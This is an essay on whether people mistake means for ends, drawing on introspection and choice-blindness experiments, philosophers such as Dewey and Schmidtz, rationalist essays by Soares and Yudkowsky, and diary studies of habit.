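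Position and word pairs influence people without being things they aim at, so a shopper could be unaware that she chose stockings because they were on the right and still know what she wanted stockings for. A study of a college teacher with a European accent comes closer to means and ends, because it concerns which of two attitudes depends on the other. Half the students saw an interview in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was cold and rigid, with the same accent in both. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and insisted that disliking it had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the accent. The saver could make the same mistake if she says that she wants a large balance for the sake of security, when the idea of security appeals to her mainly because it justifies the balance.

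Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell. People who believe they chose to write an essay against their own opinion tend to move towards the opinion in the essay. When Bem and McConnell asked such people what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one, while people in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. If desires can also change without people noticing, a woman who has come to love her balance for its own sake may sincerely but wrongly say that she always did.

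Critics have questioned the stockings study in particular. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position itself may not have influenced anyone. People may have judged the pairs one at a time from left to right, in which case the order of viewing influenced them, and those who denied an effect of position were nearly right. Nisbett and Wilson had also wondered whether shoppers hold off choosing the first things they see. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tests knowledge of what caused a decision, whereas introspection is supposed to give access to the deciding itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing and hesitating without knowing why the last pair seemed best to her.

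Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Cases chosen this way can show that people make such mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often people do.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied more ordinary choices. People made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each with nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices themselves. For the average participant, the correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and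 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. Many people had attended to only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

These people might have inferred their weights by watching themselves choose, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To check, Morris and colleagues showed all of a person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for guessing the weights accurately. The strangers did worse than the choosers themselves, so the choosers seem to have known something about their weights that their choices didn't reveal. The choosers also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

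This is good evidence that people often know what they want in a home, but it doesn't show whether they want it for its own sake. A woman can correctly report that the kitchen mattered twice as much to her as the traffic and still be wrong about whether she wants a good kitchen so she can cook or so she can be the sort of person who has one.

### Faces people had not chosen

Another weakness of the stocking study is that it shows position swayed the group but not which people it swayed, since some would have picked the pair on the right anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), a study from Lund University in Sweden, describes a way around this problem. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the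 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 rounds, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. People's explanations for switched faces were about as long, detailed and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the switched photo. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the switched photo looked solemn.

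Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, a reply to critics, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a remedy for the lack of follow-up to Nisbett and Wilson's widely cited article. Later experiments, some by the same group, found the effect with tastes, smells and political opinions.

The term "choice blindness" implies that people who don't mention a switch haven't noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer. The researchers switched eight of each person's choices and measured the size of their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they picked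 out 84 per cent of the switched ones, with few false alarms. Their pupils had widened even at switches they hadn't mentioned.

Ten people never mentioned a switch during the experiment, but they were playing along. Nine of them said later that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said that they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown.

Some of the people in Lund may have been more thoroughly fooled, because they watched a real card slide across a table, which gives a person better reason to doubt her memory than an image on a screen does. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to speak up. But Grassi and colleagues also found unreported detections when they used faces, as the Lund group had, so the original 13 per cent probably understates how much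 people noticed.

This is only partly reassuring for anyone who relies on people's stated reasons. It means that people know more about their choices than the Lund experiment suggested, but also that they will calmly defend a choice they know they didn't make if the situation seems to require it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, asked whether a better interview would help. They repeated the Lund experiment with 30 people but changed what happened after one of the three switched choices. The interviewer laid the photograph face down, instead of handing it over and asking for a reason, and led the participant back through the moment of choosing by asking what they had looked at first, what happened then and how they knew they had decided. The participant turned the picture over only after 17 to 45 minutes of this. People detected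 20 of 25 switches after such an interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one.

The interviewers did the card trick themselves, so they knew which pictures were switched and might have given something away, though the researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. A bigger problem is that noticing a switch shows only that a participant remembers *which* face she chose, as she naturally would after spending half an hour recalling it. The experiment had no independent record of *why* she chose it. The participants did give much richer descriptions of how they had zoomed in on a mouth or imagined saying hello, averaging 2,900 words against 208, but it is harder to say whether those descriptions were accurate.

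### Wanting what will not please

A person can know what she wants, and want it for itself, and still get no pleasure from it. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (the Wilson of the stocking study) call this *miswanting*. They think people are bad at predicting their own feelings and so often want things that won't please them.

Suppose the saver does fly to Lisbon and spends a week with sore feet, wishing she were at home. Whether she made a mistake depends on why she went. If she wanted to enjoy herself, the trip was a means that failed. If she wanted to see the city where her mother grew up, whether or not she had a nice time, she got what she wanted. She was not wrong about her end in either case.

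Disappointment can later mislead her about what she wanted, though. After a bad week in Lisbon, she may decide that she never really wanted to travel and must have cared about the money. That doesn't follow, because she had wanted to go there for thirty years, and a bad week doesn't change that. Similarly, the man in Soares's essay who became aimless after landing a job may have wanted the job for itself and then found that he didn't like it, so his aimlessness doesn't show that he wanted it for some other reason.

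### Perhaps there was nothing to know

People can be ignorant of why they want something only if they already want it. Many psychologists think people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and then put one together from whatever comes to mind.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made this case with bets. Suppose a man can have either a nine-in-ten chance of winning $10 or a one-in-ten chance of winning $90. Offered the choice, he takes the likely win. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he puts the higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people reverse themselves like this. One explanation is that choosing makes them think about the odds, whereas naming a price makes them think about the prize. If so, his answer depends on the question, and there may be no fact about which bet he preferred before anyone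 asked.

Frank Schilbach's economics lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (2020) covers Nisbett and Wilson's work alongside the related idea of *coherent arbitrariness*: an irrelevant number can sway the first price a person puts on something, and her later prices are then consistent with the first. The forum essay *The limits of introspection* extends this idea to goals, and suggests that people make up their goals and preferences as they go along.

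On this reading, a woman in a choice blindness experiment who had no real preference between two faces loses little by accepting the one she didn't choose. Some participants in the study by Grassi and colleagues said they had no real preference, and one called the choice a 50:50 decision. The surer people had been of a choice, the more often they spoke up when it changed. People in such experiments defend a choice they never made, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that participants can then come to prefer the option the experimenter slipped them.

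The saver who says she wants the balance for itself is mistaken only if, before she spoke, she wanted it just for what it could bring. If her reason for wanting it was not yet settled, she had nothing to be mistaken about, and saying that she wants it for itself may help make that true.

Asking her again next month won't settle the matter, because a person can repeat an invented answer as consistently as a remembered one. A better experiment would start with records of what savers did before anyone asked them why, such as ten years of bank statements and how they responded when flights got cheaper or interest rates fell. Interviewers would then begin with the subject of family for half of the savers and security for the other half. If the savers already had settled ends, the two groups should give much the same range of answers, and each person's answer should fit her record better than a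 stranger's guess would. If they were making up their ends in the interview, each group's answers should lean towards the subject it started with and fit the old records poorly.

Morris and colleagues did something like the second half of this. The weights that people reported matched 100 choices they had already made, which is hard to explain if they invented the weights when asked. They might still have invented a rule during the first few choices and then stuck to it. But the weights were for kitchens and traffic, and nobody has done the equivalent for what people want for its own sake.

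The answer probably differs from one desire to another. A brother who wants his sister to live didn't invent that desire for an interviewer, but someone who looked at two strangers' faces for a few seconds may have had very little to be wrong about. The saver wants a large balance, and has shown it every month for years. But whether she wants it *for itself* may never have been settled, because she has never had to choose between the balance and the things it could buy.

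### Asking why, and why again

The obvious way for a person to look for her ends is to ask herself why she wants something, and then why she wants that. Market researchers have turned this into a formal interview called *laddering*. The interviewer asks what a customer likes about a product, why that matters to her, why that reason matters, and so on until she has no further answer. Her first answers are features of the product, and her last is supposed to be a value.

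This can uncover a mistaken end. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody wants to ban guns to reduce crime. It may take him a moment to see that reducing crime is also a means, and that he cares about people's lives and happiness. An opponent of the ban may also want less crime but connect the ban with freedom as well, which could be an end for her or another means. The ladder works here because each step is part of how the person actually plans. The man does think a ban would reduce crime, and if he stopped thinking so, he would lose that reason for wanting one.

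But suppose one of the stocking shoppers had bought the pair on the right only because it was the last one she handled. A laddering interviewer asks why she chose it, and she says the knit is finer. That matters to her because fine stockings look smart at the office, and looking smart matters because people there take her more seriously. When the interviewer asks why she cares about that, she thinks for a while and says it comes down to self-respect.

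The four pairs were identical, so none of this can explain why she took one and left the other three, even though she may well value self-respect and smart clothes may really help her at the office. The interview began with a made-up reason, and each reason built on it was more believable than the last. If she goes home thinking that she buys stockings for the sake of her self-respect, the interview has given her an end she didn't have when she made the purchase.

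The interview would also fail with the saver. If she pays in from routine, the true answer to the first question is that it was the first of the month. That doesn't sound like an answer to the interviewer, so he asks again, and she says something about security. If she has come to love the balance, the true answer is that she likes to see it grow. He asks why that matters, and she also says something about security. The woman who really is saving for security gives the same answer, so all three have the same value at the top of their ladders. This may not matter in marketing, but it is a serious fault in a method for telling ends from means. It happens because the interviewer keeps asking until he hears something that sounds like a value, and liking to see a balance grow doesn't sound like one.

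Petitmengin and colleagues never ask "why" in their interviews because they think it draws people away from what happened and into explanations. An interviewer could likewise ask the saver what she did and pictured the last time she raised her monthly payment. He could also accept "no reason" as an answer and apply the removal test at each rung, asking, for example, whether she would still want to look smart at the office if nobody took her more seriously for it. If she would, he should stop the ladder there, even if the goal sounds shallow.

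### The last of the rodents

A person can react to a thought experiment before she has thought of an explanation for her reaction. Gloor lists several things that biodiversity might be good for, including human interests, stable ecosystems, scientific knowledge and well-being. The example of the rare rodent is meant to exclude these benefits while still involving a species that could be lost.

Suppose the rodent lives on one remote island, where no plant or predator depends on it. Nobody will ever study it or take pleasure in knowing that it exists. The last few die peacefully of old age. Has anything bad happened besides their deaths? A person who doesn't mind the extinction has reason to think that she cared about biodiversity as a means. If she does mind, she may care about biodiversity for itself, or she may feel sorry for the last animal, alone on the island.

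A second island helps to tell these apart. The same number of rodents die there, just as peacefully and with just as much company. The only difference is that thousands more live elsewhere, so the species survives. If she minds the deaths on the first island more, she seems to care about the species and not just about the animals. If she minds both equally, pity for the animals explains her reaction.

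Gloor applies the same reasoning to other supposed ends. Knowledge seems good, but its value is doubtful when it makes nobody happier and serves nobody's interests. Pain, by contrast, is bad in itself even when it is useful.

This avoids the problem of an interviewer who won't accept "no reason" as an answer, but people may still invent preferences. Hardly anyone has a view about the rodent before hearing of it, so a person may form an opinion on the spot and then stick to it. It would help to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as which island people hear about first, or whether the animal is a rodent or a beetle. If the answers change with the order of the islands, people are probably making up their minds as they listen.

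## Whether human values divide into means and ends

A person can confuse her means with her ends only if she has ends and they differ from her means. Many philosophers assume both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the default view in contemporary philosophy is *instrumentalism*, which holds that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) quotes a blunt version from Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends." On this view, a person already has her ends when she starts to reason, and reasoning can only help her work out how to reach them.

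### The ditch on the way to the lake

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected this view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and elsewhere. He argued that a person can't sensibly judge whether an end is worth pursuing until she knows what she must do and give up to reach it, and what will follow if she does. She learns these things by looking into the means. So she can't settle her ends before considering the means, and any end she starts with is provisional.

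*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but it is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a fall would injure her seriously. A hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Once she has considered all this, getting to the lake seems less attractive. Dewey thought it would be irrational for her to treat reaching the lake as a fixed end before she had looked into these obstacles.

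She should stay where she is, but Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker would also stay, without revising any ends. Ignoring the bear, suppose that reaching the lake is worth 10 to her, a bad fall is worth −100, staying put is worth 0, and she has a 0.2 chance of falling. The expected utility of crossing is then (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −12, so she stays. Reaching the lake is still worth 10 to her, and she would cross if there were a proper bridge. Only her plan has changed, so a critic could say that Dewey has confused an end with the plan for reaching it.

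Another of Dewey's examples is harder to handle this way. A man who normally cares more about price and durability than style needs a suit for job interviews. He might give style more weight than usual because he has to impress an employer. He might expect to care more about style once he has a better salary, and buy a suit that he will still like then. Or he might ignore durability because he will wear the suit only until he gets the job. In Dewey's view, the man works out how much weight to give each quality while he shops, rather than applying weights he fixed beforehand. He can't tell how much a quality matters to him until he sees it combined with others in the suits on the rail, and thinking about them can leave him caring more about style than he did before.

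Much of this is still reasoning about means, since he cares about style for its effect at the interview. But if he later takes care over his clothes on a Sunday at home, thinking about a means has given him a new end. Dewey was right that ends can change in this way, but we can still ask what the man wants for its own sake at any given time. Dewey himself accepted that deliberation has to start from something a person simply cares about, which he called "the brute act of holding something dear." He added that the person may question that attachment on another occasion.

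If ends are provisional, the saver's later wants never had to match her plan to travel. Over thirty years, she may have learned that airports exhaust her and that she likes being at home, and changed her plans. A neighbour who says she has lost sight of her goal would be holding her to a goal she had good reason to drop.

Dewey held that whether a quality such as style is an end or a means depends on how the person regards it at the time. If "regards" means "believes", people could never be mistaken about their ends, because whatever they took to be an end would be one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey understood valuing mainly as a tendency to pursue some things and avoid others, and people can easily be wrong about their own tendencies. The saver who says that her balance is what matters, and then stops paying in when the court freezes the account, would be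 wrong on Dewey's terms as well.

### A good holiday

Some ends are too vague to act on. Suppose a woman has two weeks off in August and wants a good holiday. She can't plan one until she has decided what would count as one. She thinks about walking in the hills, renting a cottage near her sister, or going to a city where the food is good. Each of these would *be* her good holiday, just as holding back from yelling at the drunk was an instance of being civil, whereas a train ticket would only be a means to it. So in choosing between them she is working out what her end is, not looking for a means to an end she already has. If much deliberation is like this, people often have no definite end to confuse their means with.

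Wiggins (1976), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found this distinction in Aristotle. Aristotle's phrase for what people deliberate about is usually translated as "means", but "what is toward the end" is closer. The phrase covers things that produce the end, as a cloak produces warmth, and things that count as achieving it, wholly or in part. Aurel Kolnai and Henry Richardson also argued that people deliberate about ends, not only means.

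Schmidtz gives a more everyday example, in which he wants some aerobic exercise and decides to run two miles. He could have used his stationary bicycle instead. To choose between them, he considers which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the bicycle will bother the neighbours at that hour. If he still can't decide, he says, he should just pick one.

He can pick either because he doesn't much mind what kind of exercise he gets. The woman cares a good deal about her holiday, and her end has some content even though it is vague. She knows that two weeks in an airport wouldn't do, and that a walking tour she hated would not have been a good holiday, however much it resembled the one she planned. The train ticket is a means whichever holiday she settles on. People specify some of their ends as they go along, but they are seldom so undecided that nothing they do is merely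 a means.

It is less clear whether she can specify her end *wrongly*. As Wiggins reads him, Aristotle treated discovering the end as partly an intellectual problem, one that a wise person gets right. On this view, we wish for something because we think it good, and wishing for it doesn't make it good, so a woman who decides that the best holiday is the most expensive one may be mistaken. Someone who thinks that people construct their preferences when asked for them would say that her decision determines what is best for her.

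Some ways of correcting a specification don't require either view. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a philosophy dissertation, argues that when a person learns what the things she wants are really like, she may find that her desires conflict and that reason requires her to revise them. The woman might want both complete quiet and a lively harbour until she learns how noisy harbours are in August. The dissertation also describes attending to pleasure as a way of finding out what is worth wanting for itself. During the holiday, she may notice that she has most enjoyed an hour reading in the garden, and plan next summer around that.

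Specifications can also go out of date. Suppose she decided at twenty-five that a good holiday meant a beach. At fifty she still books one every August, but is bored within a few days. The beach was her idea of what a good holiday is, rather than a means to one, so she has not mistaken a means for an end. Her problem resembles that of the learner whose stored values lagged behind her taste for chocolate, and she might do best to ask herself again what she would enjoy.

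### Goals compared with genes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that terminal goals are a distinct kind of goal, and he compares goals with genes. Suppose a biologist sorted genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which reproduction exists to pass on. She might class the genes for chlorophyll as terminal, because plants have hardly altered them and the rest of a plant's genes have evolved in ways that help pass them on. Her theory would make many correct predictions, but its explanation would be wrong. The chlorophyll genes came early and many later genes came to depend on them, so almost any change to them breaks something else. Without that dependence, a substitute that worked as well could replace them.

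Ngo thinks that human values develop in much the same way. A child starts with a few early values and finds strategies for serving them. Strategies that work become entrenched, and she builds further strategies on top of them. The more goals depend on a given goal, the harder it is to replace. If so-called terminal goals differ from other goals only in this way, the difference is one of degree, and they are not a separate kind of goal.

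The saver could have become thrifty as a girl because being careful with her pocket money pleased her mother. She might then have chosen a steady job because it suited a careful person, married a man who felt the same way about money, and bought a small house. Her mother has since died, but giving up thrift at sixty-five would unsettle her marriage and most of her habits, so she would resist it fiercely and look very much like someone who wants to be thrifty for its own sake.

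One reader of Ngo's comparison replied that some goals are plainly terminal, such as eating chocolate and staying alive. A man may want spinach only because he believes it is healthy, as the brother wanted penicillin only because he believed it would work. His taste for chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief, since he likes it even though he thinks it is bad for him. This looks like a difference in kind, because learning that spinach is unhealthy would show that he was mistaken to want it, but no discovery about nutrition could show that he was mistaken to like chocolate.

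Another reader pointed out that many people do a job for decades without growing to love it, and that many try something with no particular purpose and love it the first time. So useful strategies don't always harden into ends, and people also acquire ends in other ways.

Chocolate is a convincing example. Staying alive is slightly less convincing, because people also want to live for what they can do with their lives, and Schmidtz argues that the bare wish to survive weakens in people who find nothing to live for. The reply refutes the claim that no goals are terminal, but it doesn't settle harder cases such as thrift or show that every goal is clearly either a means or an end.

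Ngo's comparison concerns how many other goals depend on a goal, whereas the removal test concerns whether the goal itself depends on anything further. Much of the saver's life may depend on her thrift, whether she now wants it for its own sake or only for the peaceful life it supports. To find out which, we could ask her to imagine keeping the marriage, the house and her peace of mind without having to be thrifty. If she would be glad to stop counting pennies, thrift was a means that had become very hard to replace. If she would miss being thrifty, it is an end. So the comparison doesn't remove the distinction between means and ends, but it suggests another way to acquire a mistaken end, because a goal that would be painful to give up can easily feel like one that a person wants for its own sake.

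*Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, an economics treatise, argues that the distinction between means and ends applies to all purposive action, because anyone who acts on purpose has an end and must use some means to reach it. A means can become an end in itself while still serving a further end, and this doesn't undermine the distinction. The argument is right about single actions. But saying that the saver has lost track of her ends assumes that some end lasts across actions and years, and logic can't establish that.

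Some people look for their terminal goals and find nothing. *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* describes one such case. When friends asked the writer to name some terminal goals, the writer's immediate reaction was "but brains don't work that way!" The writer stammered, then hid in a corner to try to come up with some. The writer acts from virtues instead, and wanted to be brave as a child and loyal later on. That meant staying in jobs and friendships that a colder calculation might have ended, partly because leaving would have weakened the habit of loyalty.

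This is less of a counterexample than the writer thinks. The friends seem to have meant a large outcome, such as saving the world, from which a person can work backwards to a plan. Someone without such a goal may still want to be loyal for its own sake, in which case loyalty is an end. Loyalty may also be partly a means, because the writer has practical reasons to rely on virtues, which give an answer when one is too rushed or tired to work out the consequences. Either way, a person may overlook her ends because she is looking for something grander.

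### Ends that are useful to have

*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Harry Frankfurt, 1992) describes the familiar distinction between means and ends as relying on two sharply distinct kinds of consideration. One is usefulness, which gives a means all of its value. But having an end can also be useful. The blogger David MacIver (2025) summarises Frankfurt as holding that people take on final ends to avoid boredom. MacIver adds that people sometimes start with a means and then look for an end. For example, MacIver has a stock of anecdotes that serve no purpose, feels that they must be for something, and would like to find an end that gives them a use.

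Schmidtz explains in detail how someone could choose an end for a reason and still hold it as an end. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do *something*. She settles on medicine, trains as a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, from the word for Socrates' method of teaching, which people compare to midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by acquiring other ends.

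Schmidtz distinguishes Kate's reason for *choosing* an end from her reason for *pursuing* it. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that surgery is just a means to having a career if she took it up in order to have one. Once she has settled on surgery, she has achieved what she wanted as a teenager, so that goal can't be her reason for going to work each day. If she had wanted only prestige, she would have to go on earning it, and she would lose her reason for being a surgeon if she stopped caring about it.

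Kate may still be glad to have a career. Schmidtz compares this to how he values his car all the time but chases it only when the parking brake fails and it starts to roll down a hill.

A more determined critic could say that choosing something as an end means taking it to be good in itself, so the reason for choosing it must be the same as the reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz thinks that only psychology could show this, because nothing in the meaning of the words requires it. He offers his own love of writing as a counterexample. It may have gotten him his job at a research university, and when he started to cultivate it, he may even have known that good things happen to people who love to write. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he won't want to write after he retires. Retirement is a real but imperfect version of the removal test, since a retired professor might also write from habit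 or for his reputation.

Schmidtz admits that some people still pursue their careers for the money, or just to keep busy. He also doubts that people usually acquire ends by a single act of will. Someone who wants a person to love comes to love somebody by spending time with him and finding that she cares whether he is happy. She can't simply decide to love the next person who comes along. Frankfurt, whom Schmidtz quotes, says that nobody can ask what her ends should be unless she already cares about some things. Schmidtz accepts this but says that these initial concerns need not last. He compares them to a launching pad, which the rocket no longer needs after takeoff.

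Schmidtz uses this idea to build a chain of reasons in which every end has a reason behind it. Kate studies anatomy so that she can perform surgery. She values surgery for its own sake, but choosing it gave her a career, and a career gives her something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and surviving allows her to go on performing surgery. The chain is now a circle, but Schmidtz doesn't think it is a vicious one, because each link is a factual claim about how one thing helps with another.

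The circle shows that Kate has reason to have *some* absorbing end, but not why it should be surgery. Collecting bottle tops would also do, if she could care enough about it. Likewise, a woman of sixty-five who has lost her travelling companion may badly need something to live for, and watching her savings grow could give her that. But an end can be useful to have without being a particularly good one, so she can't judge from its usefulness alone whether she should be glad to have it.

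*The Paradox of the End* concludes, more drastically, that if striving towards our ends is what makes us happy and gives our lives meaning, then achieving them takes those benefits away, so we ought both to try and not to try to achieve them. It would also follow that the striving is the real end and what we had called the end is only a means to it.

This happens to some people, but it doesn't follow from the fact that striving makes them happy. Schmidtz points out that we have to care about a goal independently before achieving it gives us anything to be happy about. Suppose one of Kate's patients recovers on the morning of the operation and no longer needs it. If Kate is disappointed not to operate, operating was at least part of what she wanted. If she is simply delighted, she cared about the patient, however much meaning she finds in her work.

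### Loving music in order to be a star

Kate's teenage goal disappeared when she achieved it. Soares's aspiring rock star is in a more awkward position, because she still wants fame while she tries to make music an end in itself. *Dark Arts of Rationality* recommends this change because she would play better if she loved music.

Soares defends the general idea with a thought experiment. A powerful being offers to bring about one of a person's ends, A, without any effort on her part. In exchange, she must replace A with a new end, B, which she doesn't yet care about. The being guarantees that B won't interfere with her other ends, and that achieving it will take less time and fewer resources than A would have taken. Suppose that A would have taken her ten years and B will take six. By accepting, she gets A and also has four more years for everything else she cares about. She should therefore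 accept, judging only by the ends she has now. (Soares stipulates that she doesn't mind what happens after A comes about. A mother whose end was her son's happiness would hardly agree to stop caring about him once he was happy.)

Soares thinks ordinary life offers bargains of this sort because people don't directly control their motivation. They work harder at what they want to do for its own sake than at what they make themselves do for the sake of something else. Dewey made a similar point about schools in *Educational Values*. He thought a pupil should at some point enjoy arithmetic, like poetry, for its own sake, because otherwise it will be less useful to her when she needs it for something else.

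But the musician might play best if she stopped wanting to be a star. She would then have to either give up her original goal to have the best chance of achieving it, or keep the goal and accept a worse chance. Soares's solution was for her to treat music as an end in one mental compartment, know in another that it is a means, and keep the two separate. In a later note disowning the essay, Soares admits to not having been skilled enough to keep what was good in such techniques and discard what was bad.

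The musician doesn't need the compartments if her reason for taking up an end can differ from her reason for acting on it. She can know that she set out to love music because it would help her career, and still play because she loves it. This doesn't require a false belief, since she can love music without thinking that it is useless or that she always loved it. Allport's reluctant mother came to love her child without planning to, but her love would have been just as real if she had hoped for it from the start.

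Whether the musician values music as an end depends on what she would do if it stopped serving her career. If she would sell her sitar when she learned that fame depends on luck, music is still a means, and she probably won't get the extra motivation either. If she would keep playing, music has become an end, but it may interfere with her pursuit of fame, because she might turn down a trite song that would have made her famous. A person can adopt an end because it is useful, but if she would drop it whenever it stopped being useful, she doesn't hold it for its own sake.

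She also has to acquire the desire itself. Soares's advice to convince oneself to *believe* that a means is an end could go wrong here. A musician who follows it may end up sincerely telling people that she lives for music while she still cuts corners in practice and daydreams about stardom. She would then have the belief without the desire, a mistaken end she has brought on herself. She would do better to play with people she likes, choose pieces she enjoys, and see whether she starts to pick up the sitar when she has no need to practise.

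## How common the confusion is

The aspiring musician would be changing her goals on purpose, but Soares thinks many people have ended up with silly goals without thinking about it. He claims in *Dark Arts of Rationality* that we have all met somebody who treats money or a job as an end. Yudkowsky, by contrast, writes in *Lost Purposes* that people keep track of their goals well enough when the whole plan is in their own heads. He expects trouble mainly from bureaucracies and abstract philosophising. One of his examples is people who think up wishes for an imagined all-powerful AI and never ask why a wish seems good to them.

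Both could be right, because they have different goals in mind. A shopper who puts her car keys in her pocket has worked out for herself that she needs them. Hardly anyone works out for herself that she needs a good job, because her parents and teachers have told her so since childhood. Yudkowsky remembers having to recite a Hebrew prayer when he was about five. When he asked what the words meant, he was told he didn't need to know, because the prayer would work anyway. His classmates recited it without asking. Nobody had given them a purpose to lose track of, and some people may take up a career in the same way.

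Not all of Soares's own acquaintances are confused. The essay mentions a friend, Alexei, who was "earning to give", which means taking a job in order to donate much of the pay. Alexei knew exactly what his job was for, and that was part of his difficulty. He found the daily work unsatisfying and wondered whether he would do better if he made working well an end in itself.

David Udell applies Soares's complaint to politics in an essay on LessWrong, the online forum that also hosts Soares's essay. Udell thinks many people in politics confuse means with ends. A policy is a tool, so someone who learns of a better way to get what she wanted from it should be able to drop it without much distress. Instead, people build their identities around policies, and changing their minds becomes an ordeal.

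People cling to policies, but they can do so without confusing means with ends. Suppose a man supports a gun ban because he thinks it would save lives, then reads a study concluding that such a ban saved nobody. If he doubts the study and still believes the ban would save lives, he has good reason to keep supporting it. He might also keep supporting it because he would lose his friends by changing sides. We would learn about his ends only if he fully accepted that the ban was useless. If he then lost interest in a ban he had always called a matter of principle, he had mistaken a means for an end. If he still wanted it, he might have come to want it for its own sake. Political arguments rarely provide this test, because people seldom accept the other side's facts.

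One reader of Udell's post mostly agreed with it, but suspected Udell of assuming that other people think the same way Udell does. The reader saw little evidence that many people can tell the two kinds of goal apart, or that they have ends more abstract than comfort and procreation. Ordinary errands suggest that people can tell them apart, since even those who have never heard the word "instrumental" stop looking for their keys when they hear that the shop they were going to is shut. If the reader is right that most people's ends are simple, there may be less confusion in politics than Udell thinks, because a voter who wants a comfortable home and safe children, and backs whichever party seems likely to protect them, has no more abstract end to lose sight of.

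Everyone in this dispute generalises from people they have met or argued with, and nobody offers a count.

### People, goals and decisions

How common the confusion is depends on whether we count people, goals or decisions, and it isn't obvious which we should use. Suppose a hundred people have twenty lasting goals each, and sixty of the people are confused about money but nothing else. Most people are then confused, as Soares might expect. But the confusion affects only 60 of the group's 2,000 goals, or 3 per cent, so Yudkowsky could fairly say that people nearly always know what they are after. If money guides 30 in every 100 decisions that the sixty make, and everyone makes equally many decisions, the confusion affects 18 per cent of all decisions. "People typically confuse means with ends" is therefore true of this group only if it means most people, rather than most goals or decisions.

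To estimate how many people are confused, researchers would need a representative sample, and would have to examine each person closely enough to find one confusion among twenty goals. To estimate what share of goals is affected, they would need a fair selection of each person's goals, including mundane ones such as keeping their teeth. Looking only at money and careers, where they already suspect confusion, would make the estimate too high. To estimate what share of decisions is affected, they would have to find out what people were doing at ordinary moments and why. Psychologists who study habit have done something like this.

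### A watch that chimes every hour

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they did the activity, and whether they usually did it in the same place. In one study, 70 students recorded a single activity at each chime for one day. In another, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35 per cent of the activities in the first study and 43 per cent in the second. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, reported a figure of about 45 per cent for students and people in the wider community.

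The students often thought about something else during their habits. In the larger study, their thoughts matched what they were doing for 44 per cent of habits and 60 per cent of other activities. But people can think about something else without forgetting why they are doing what they do, so these figures don't measure how often the students forgot the point of a habit. A student who worries about a maths test while she brushes her teeth still wants clean teeth. If her dentist told her that the brushing was damaging them, she would presumably stop.

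*Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* points out that a person may repeat an action under the same conditions quite consciously, rather than automatically. A student with an exam in June might go to the same library desk every morning in May and think hard about why she is there.

The students also rated their habits about 0.7 points less important to their personal goals than their other activities, on a five-point scale. Soares's complaint is about what people live for, and we can't learn much about that by counting how often they study, watch television or brush their teeth in the usual place.

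Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked about intentions as well. Six times a day for a week, 105 people in Britain and Australia reported what they were doing. Habit can start an action, as when someone puts the kettle on because she has just come through the door. It can also guide how an action is done, as when she decides she wants tea and then makes it without thinking about the steps. The researchers measured these separately and found that habit started 65 per cent of the actions and guided 88 per cent. Of all the actions, 76 per cent were in line with what the person intended.

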